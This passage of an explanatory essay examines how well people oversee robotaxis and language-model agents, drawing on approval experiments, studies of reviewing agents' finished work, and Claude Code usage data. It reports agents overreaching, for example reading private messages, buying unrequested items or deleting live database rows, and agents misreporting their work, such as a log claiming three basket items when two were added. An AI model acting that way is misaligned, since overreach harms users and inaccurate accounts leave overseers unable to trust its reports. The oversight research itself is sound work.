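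Other road studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers used phones and other devices more and looked away from the road for longer when using Level 2 systems than when driving manually. The vigilance decrement may explain some of this, but many drivers also choose to do something else once the car seems to be driving well.

### When a robotaxi asks for advice

A robotaxi has no driver to help when its software has trouble with a situation, so Waymo uses remote workers called fleet response agents. Waymo's driving software relies heavily on neural networks, so it is at least partly learned. As in robot-gated intervention, the car requests help when its software is uncertain.

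Waymo's response agents don't steer, brake or accelerate. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) said they generally answer multiple-choice questions from the car. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reports that the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits and can reject the answer.

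This interface is easy to learn, but it limits what the agent can communicate. Choosing one of four answers conveys at most two bits, and an agent who sees a danger that the question doesn't mention may have no way to report it. A delayed or mistaken answer is less dangerous than a delayed or mistaken turn of the wheel, because the software on board can still react to a pedestrian. Advice is therefore safer than remote driving over an unreliable connection, but the agent can't prevent some of the software's mistakes.

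Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Pena, told a US Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that some of the agents worked in the Philippines, but he did not have figures for how many were overseas. Waymo requires agents to hold a car or van licence and regularly checks their driving history, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). The company also says that agents undergo background checks and drug screening, and train in local US traffic rules. These requirements exclude some unsuitable people but don't measure how quickly or accurately agents respond.

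Senator Edward Markey objected that agents might see out-of-date information, that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers, and that overseas workers might not know American roads. The agents' licences and training partly address the concern about American roads. To address the concern about out-of-date information, Waymo would need to show how old the images are when agents see them and how long the car then waits for a reply.

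Staffing depends heavily on how often cars request help. The Straits Times put Waymo's fleet at about 2,500 cars in early 2026. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the requests would take about 21 hours of work every hour. Waymo would need 30 agents on duty to keep each one busy no more than 70% of the time. If a power cut then made one car in ten request help at the same moment, those 30 agents would have 250 requests to answer, and the last cars would wait about four minutes, a delay that an average response time could hide.

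Remote advice can fail because the car doesn't request help or because the agent gives a wrong answer. US investigators are looking into several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past school buses while children were getting on or off. If the car in one of these incidents never requested help, it needs to get better at detecting when to do so. If an agent misread the scene, the agents may need better images or more training.

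Both problems may become more common as the service expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company deploys them in 15 US cities and more. The number of glitches would probably rise as the fleet grows even if each car became safer, so a higher count alone isn't evidence that the software is getting worse.

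Some robotaxis also leave passengers with no conventional way to take over. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car uses learned driving software, like Tesla's other cars, but it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees it make a mistake can't take the wheel. On the day service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

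## Experiments on catching a language model agent's errors

Someone overseeing a language model agent usually has longer to catch an error than a driver, who may have only a few seconds to notice a stopped car. The agent can wait for approval or leave its finished work for inspection, so if people still miss its errors, lack of time is probably not the main reason.

Researchers have tested two kinds of checking. In live review, a person sees a proposed action and can stop it before the agent carries it out. In review after the fact, the person judges finished work, such as an answer or a piece of code. People who are careful about one may not be careful about the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action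 without looking closely.

### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people answer these prompts. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

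Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated check, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

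Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to the check's would have raised total catches from 937 to 943. If people and software made unrelated mistakes, the expected gain would have been about 16 catches instead of six.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement but is much steeper than in most laboratory studies. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If the testers who reached 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start, fatigue would explain only part of the difference.

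With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, and the study's design is a bigger concern. Anthropic published the result to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and might have read more carefully if they had. But even if they had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed more than half.

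The figures also leave out false alarms, meaning safe commands that the check blocked or the testers refused. If the testers refused about 3% of harmless prompts, roughly the refusal rate in ordinary use of Claude Code, their sensitivity (*d*′) would be about 0.8. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones has a *d*′ of 2.93. The experiment doesn't show whether testers failed to read the command, failed to understand it or didn't care what it did.

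### Everyday actions and rules written in advance

People did much better in another live test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant on a day that included a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8.

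The difference likely arose because the prompts used plain language instead of computer commands, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so people had good reason to stay alert. The measure also mixes whether people noticed overreach with whether they minded it. For example, 88% of this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of those who approved the call may have noticed that nobody had asked for it and been glad of it anyway.

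A second group saw fewer prompts because a language model had screened the actions first. The model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to people for review, including all seven cases of overreach. Overreach made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for the first group, yet people blocked only 53.9% of it. Screening didn't make people any better at stopping overreach, although it is meant to let them concentrate on the actions that matter. This may be partly because the prompts described the actions in the same words as before. Prompts that explained why the model had flagged each action might have worked better.

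The third group wrote rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to decide on every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

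Both of the actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any necessary action. Only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that no necessary action would need private information, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it left them to catch the overreach themselves. Yan can't explain why this group approved more of the actions it saw. Recruitment for the rules group also continued after the other two groups were complete, though the result was similar among the people recruited at the start.

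Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and offer to turn them into a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tired user might confirm the proposed rule as quickly as the earlier requests.

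### Finished answers from a browser agent

Approval decisions are quick, so they show little about how people look for errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. The agent records its steps in a trace, with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

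In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could watch and redirect the agent as it worked, though many concentrated on the final result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three people noticed. Another person believed an entry in the agent's log that three items had been added to a shopping basket, although the browser had added only two.

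Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a written justification of the answer, with phrases that linked to screenshots (the citation display);
- a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made (the specification display).

People looked at finished tasks and judged whether each answer was right. The full trace was still available.

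| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly, and one wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." The flowchart showed the process most prominently, and people can miss a mistake in how a step was carried out when the plan is sensible.

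In the third study, the researchers attached the specification to the trace. Clicking a requirement took the person to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon marked the requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

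*g* = *J*(*M*₁ − *M*₂)/*s*

Here *M*₁ is the average with the new display, *M*₂ is the average with the old one, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a correction for small samples. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old. With *s* at about 61.7 seconds and *J* at 0.97, *g* is −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

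| | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

For accuracy, the researchers used a version of *g* that allows for the same people having tried both displays.

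The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more of the right answers with the new one. With the new display, people were also more confident after missing an error than after catching one (4.82 against 4.23).

The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the time saving includes zero. The time comparison covers only the errors that people caught, which may have differed between the two displays. The increase in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. So the study gives little reason to expect people to catch more errors with the new display, and it raises some concern that the display makes them overconfident.

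The icons may have contributed to that. The researchers prepared them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. People could also do the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have narrowed the gap between the displays, and few people would go to that trouble in everyday use.

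### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. Thirty-six people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent wrote two of the functions correctly. Two others had silent defects, which passed the study's automatic checks, and the last two had visible failures, where the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

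One function was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds. Its silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided or testing a cancelled charge didn't reveal this. To expose the defect by testing, someone had to enter something like a $50 charge and a $50 refund, and notice that the total was $50 instead of zero.

People readily identified the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. That rate ranged from 8% to 75% across functions, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. One defect per three functions is probably far more than most users would expect, which may have made people more careful than usual.

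Beginner programmers fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. The training needed for this job therefore seems to be mostly in programming, which takes far longer to learn than using the agent.

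Most people who missed a defect had checked for one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got in the two rounds of the study:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
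| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

In each round, people fixed one more defect in other ways. The most common failure was to do some checking but none that was specific to the task. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Five people produced output that exposed the defect but still didn't recognise it.

The amount of checking hardly changed between the rounds, but its quality improved, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Every participant saw this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

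Confidence was a poor guide to success. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix a silent defect. Time spent was a better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on the others, though the longer time includes fixing the code. People who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke counts could easily mislead a manager about who was paying attention.

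### Looking reasonable is weak evidence

In both sets of after-the-fact studies, people tended to look for signs that the work had gone well, such as a sensible plan, a supporting screenshot or a passed check, and to stop once they found one. These signs are often present even when the work is wrong. A sign's value as evidence depends on how much less likely it would be if there were a fault.

Suppose a share *q* of an agent's outputs are faulty, that faulty outputs pass some check with probability *f*, and that good ones pass with probability *c*. The chance that an output is faulty after it has passed is

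*qf*/(*qf* + (1 − *q*)*c*)

If an agent gets 20% of its outputs wrong, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the good outputs and 90% of the faulty ones, seeing a reasonable process lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to 19%. If the output instead passes a test that every good output and only 10% of faulty ones pass, the chance falls to 2.4%. The automatic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* couldn't help with silent defects because the researchers had chosen defects that passed those checks.

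This explains how people could check a lot, feel confident and still miss the fault. It also explains why programming experience helped, since a person has to know how code tends to go wrong to choose a test that would reveal the fault.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator using websites with built-in traps, such as boxes ticked in advance to share personal data. They could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. Compared with doing the tasks themselves, they avoided traps more often on 10 of the 16 websites, equally often on four and less often on two, but they reported noticing fewer traps. Operator avoided many of the traps by itself, so the improvement wasn't all due to supervision. People mostly intervened when the agent did something unexpected and accepted the rest, so they had little protection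 from traps that left its behaviour looking normal. Some never looked at the products the agent hadn't chosen.

The explanation fits Anthropic's experiment less well. Its testers didn't need to devise a test, because the evidence of danger was in the command on the screen. They may have assumed a command was safe because the earlier ones had been, or they may have stopped reading. The experiment recorded only their answers, so it can't distinguish the two.

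### Remedies that have been tried

An interface could direct people towards evidence that would expose a fault. The specification display did this in part by listing assumptions that people could question. Participants liked the assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the display also showed green ticks for requirements the agent reported meeting, which gave people another sign that the process had gone well.

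In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true, such as that a total is never negative. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. When an agent writes tests for its own code, people may therefore misjudge the tests as well as the code.

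Checking an agent's work earlier can reduce how much must be redone after an error. If an agent gets each step right 91% of the time, it has a 57% chance of getting all of the first six steps right and a 32% chance of getting all of the first 12 right. A check after the sixth step can stop the agent from building on a mistake, but it takes time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a method for choosing the best times to check, based on how often the agent fails and how long people need to inspect and redo its work.

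In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, checks at these moments cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end. Eighty-one percent of participants preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also quicker, because people had fewer steps to think about.

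These results are about time, not whether people can detect errors. The method assumes that a person who inspects a step can tell whether it is right, which people failed to do with the silent defects. Participants also had good reason to look for errors, since six of each person's seven tasks contained one. More frequent checks should help with errors that people can recognise, but there is little reason to expect them to help with errors that look fine.

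There is better evidence that seeing failures helps people catch errors, though the effect may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the drop is real, an occasional planted failure would keep people alert only briefly, and they would have many chances to relax when working with an agent that is nearly always right.

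*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether automated monitors can find important choices an agent made without telling the user, such as assumptions it made because the instructions were incomplete. The monitors must also find evidence the user could use to verify each choice. A monitor that did this well might have pointed out that the aquarium's youth price was an estimate, which half of the people affected didn't notice.

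For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting requirements that no test has covered. With the billing function, the software could show that nobody had tried a refund. They haven't tested this idea with people. Highlighting would address the most common breakdown in their study, failing to check anything specific to the task, but the person would still have to know the right total.

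## Observation of people overseeing language model agents at work

Observation can show how people supervise agents on projects they care about, when no researcher has given them a reason to look for errors. Nobody has a count of the errors people miss in ordinary work, whereas researchers can count them in experiments because they know which of the agent's actions and answers are wrong. The largest observational studies come from Anthropic, which has records of how people use Claude Code.

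### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code works in turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work on a user's message and ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask something, or the user interrupts it. In early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

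Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they seldom need to interrupt, while people who let the agent run have to interrupt it. But this means interruptions would rise even if people noticed the same problems as before and only changed how they stopped them.

Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, and harder tasks need more correction. If their turns last longer, each turn also gives them more time to interrupt. A person who interrupts once every 20 minutes of agent work will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and 10% of two-minute turns.

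The rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much individuals changed. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the article appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to let the agent run from the beginning.

### Commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

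The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate for commands therefore doesn't show that people read plans but click through commands, though some probably do. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which is much less informative than a plan or a preview of changes to a file.

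Refusing a command also does less than rejecting a plan, because it blocks one action rather than a whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between the two. A developer who wants the agent to use a different database has good reason to reject the plan but may not object to any particular command. The 39% is therefore good evidence that people will overrule an agent about what to do, but weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step.

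### Skilled supervision or fading attention

These records fit two different explanations. Experienced users may have learned when to intervene, so they let the agent run and step in at the right moments. Or they may have grown tired of prompts and stopped paying attention, so they interrupt only when a problem becomes obvious.

Anthropic leans towards skilled supervision as the explanation, mainly because interruptions rise along with auto-approval. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks also doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, the models and the product improved during those months, so the employees may simply have had fewer mistakes to correct.

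Three studies provide more direct evidence of inattention. The paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports the habits of 16 people questioned before a new permission system was tested. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more frequent approval without a close look.

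Interruptions are also a poor sign of skill because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users made another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may be quite good at checking whether the agent is doing what they asked, but pay little attention to what else it might damage.

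The approval rate can't settle this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. One user refuses 30, including nine of the harmful ones. Another refuses 30 at random and will most likely catch none. Both have an approval rate of 97%. Other measurements would separate them:

| Measurement | Skilled supervision | Fading attention |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Much more common for harmful actions than for harmless ones | About equally rare for both |
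| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Late, often after the damage |
| Errors that independent reviewers find in finished work | No more common among experienced users | More common among experienced users |

A company could collect these data by showing willing users an occasional fake dangerous command at random moments in their real work, and following the same people for months. It could also pay engineers to inspect a random sample of finished sessions, because without that nobody knows how many errors users miss.

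### Evidence about harm

The closest thing to such data in the usage records is a comparison of sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each one. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% in auto mode, which relies on the automated check instead.

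This suggests that manual approval often fails to prevent harm, but the comparison between the modes is weak. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had different projects. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be lower there even if the two modes were equally safe. The company had the same interest in this result as in its approval experiment.

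Averages are also a poor guide to how the most careful reviewers perform. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said then that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the check was "arguably a regression".

Independent records give another reason not to judge supervision by how often people object. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of its turns. The rate was about the same regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote.

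An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, and 0.15 when the developer and the agent both wrote some of it. Baumann and colleagues' data show that people can object just as often and still let more vulnerabilities through. The data don't prove that weaker supervision caused the difference, because the projects probably differed too and scanners make mistakes.

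*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, 105 of which involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these 105, the actions were auto-approved, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. These numbers help explain how review fails, but they can't show how often it does, because they cover only reported problems.

### When the agent asks first

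People would have less to watch for if agents stopped whenever they needed help. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%).

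These questions matter most on complex tasks because people are less involved in them. Anthropic estimates that, among customers who build their own agents on its models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

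Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies observed different developers and may have counted questions differently, so it is unclear whether agents generally stop themselves more often than people stop them.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of safety. An agent can ask about trivial choices and then delete the wrong folder without asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A more useful measure would be how many serious mistakes an agent made after asking a question and how many it made without asking.

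In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. An agent could follow a fixed rule to check before critical changes, but it can ask about an ambiguity only if it detects one, just as a robot can call for help only with problems it detects.

### Whether coding expertise matters

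Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each transcript. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is consistent with their willingness to reject plans but not commands.

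The model also used a five-point scale to rate each person's expertise in the task, which is different from coding skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

The study counts a session as a verified success if the model rated the user's aim as achieved and there was firm evidence of this, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. It compares sessions that match in kind, estimated value, month and subject, and whose users have similar occupations.

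| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit. A typical prompt from an expert also led to more actions, 12 compared with five for a novice.

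Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming.

That conclusion is reasonable for getting an agent to finish a task, but not for checking the result. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and the study would usually count such a session as a success. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more defects of that kind than beginners did. So a coding background may matter a good deal for noticing an agent's mistakes, even if it matters little for directing the agent.

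The expertise ratings are also somewhat circular. The model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, and it judged success from the same transcript, so a person whose session goes smoothly may look more expert. The occupations are uncertain too, since the model could infer one in only about 70% of sessions. The link between expertise and success is probably real, because it appears in every measure the study used, but its size is doubtful.

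### Planning before and reviewing after

Usage records don't show what people were doing between prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers who regularly used coding agents how they oversaw them. The developers did a lot of work before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with it and split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. Afterwards, they read the changes and ran tests.

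Participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small enough that people could quickly wait and check the result. Steering in the middle of a run also worked badly. One developer found that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Watching an agent is less useful if correcting it halfway means starting over.

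Reviewing had its own difficulties. Developers found it slow to read code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed one thing they felt they had to check everything again. They saved time with four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
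- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes scrutiny where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." But how closely developers supervised agents depended on the stakes. Another developer read and approved every line of code for serious work, while some let agents run freely on prototypes.

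These interviews seem to conflict with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviews took place a year earlier, in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, which give people more reason to check on the agent. Both studies also rely on self-reports.

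People can interrupt an agent after only an occasional glance at the screen. Some of the interviewed developers noticed trouble because a run was taking unusually long, and 17% of the interruptions in the usage records came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A higher interruption rate therefore may not mean closer monitoring.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They described supervision in seven stages, listing waiting separately from monitoring. They then applied this description to Reddit discussions, where developers said they put most of their effort into planning, had other agents do some of the supervising, and turned repeated corrections into reusable instructions. Both studies suggest that developers do much of their steering before a run begins.

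In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% of respondents found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most common complaint was having to understand and review code they hadn't written.

### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Some people are assigned to check an AI system and may not benefit from it themselves. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. A chatbot helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour.

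The tutors read conversations after they had ended, so the study isn't about real-time oversight, but it lasted long enough to show what happens to people's motivation. Sterz and colleagues count fitting intentions among the conditions for effective oversight, and a reviewer who sees no point in the job may stop doing it properly.

By the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors were calling the work boring, tiring and tedious. They couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything, and some felt the work wasn't a tutor's job. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors had few complaints about the amount of work or their freedom in doing it.

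The researchers had expected some of this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had given people 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by a model, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to understand their role and the system, contribute something meaningful and talk to other reviewers. In the ninth week of the tutor study, the researchers introduced changes based on these needs and on what the tutors had told them.

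| Problem | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive conversations | A filter for choosing which to read | Tutors could pick more interesting ones, but the work was still repetitive |
| Little contact with other tutors | A page for sharing and discussing conversations | Tutors valued the sense of community |
| No comments on their reviews | An inbox with comments | Useful, but tutors wanted comments more often |
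| No visible effect on the chatbot | One update to its instructions, based on their feedback | Tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered |
| No contact with students | One-way messages to anonymous students | Some tutors could intervene more directly, but felt little connection |
| No agreed standard for good answers | None | Tutors still made contradictory judgements |

The filter and the sharing page worked because the interface had caused part of the problem. The tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations privately, and the new page gave them a proper place for this.

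The doubts about impact came from how the course had organised the reviewing. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students, so the chatbot's instructions changed only once in three months. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant most reviews had no visible result. A better screen would have had little to show the tutors, because nothing was done with their feedback for most of the course.

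The interface also could not supply the missing standard. One tutor saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in the next, and others asked for guidance so that everyone would judge alike. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to decide how the chatbot should behave. Until then, its behaviour depends on who reviews it, and nobody can tell whether a reviewer has missed an error, because nobody has defined what counts as one.

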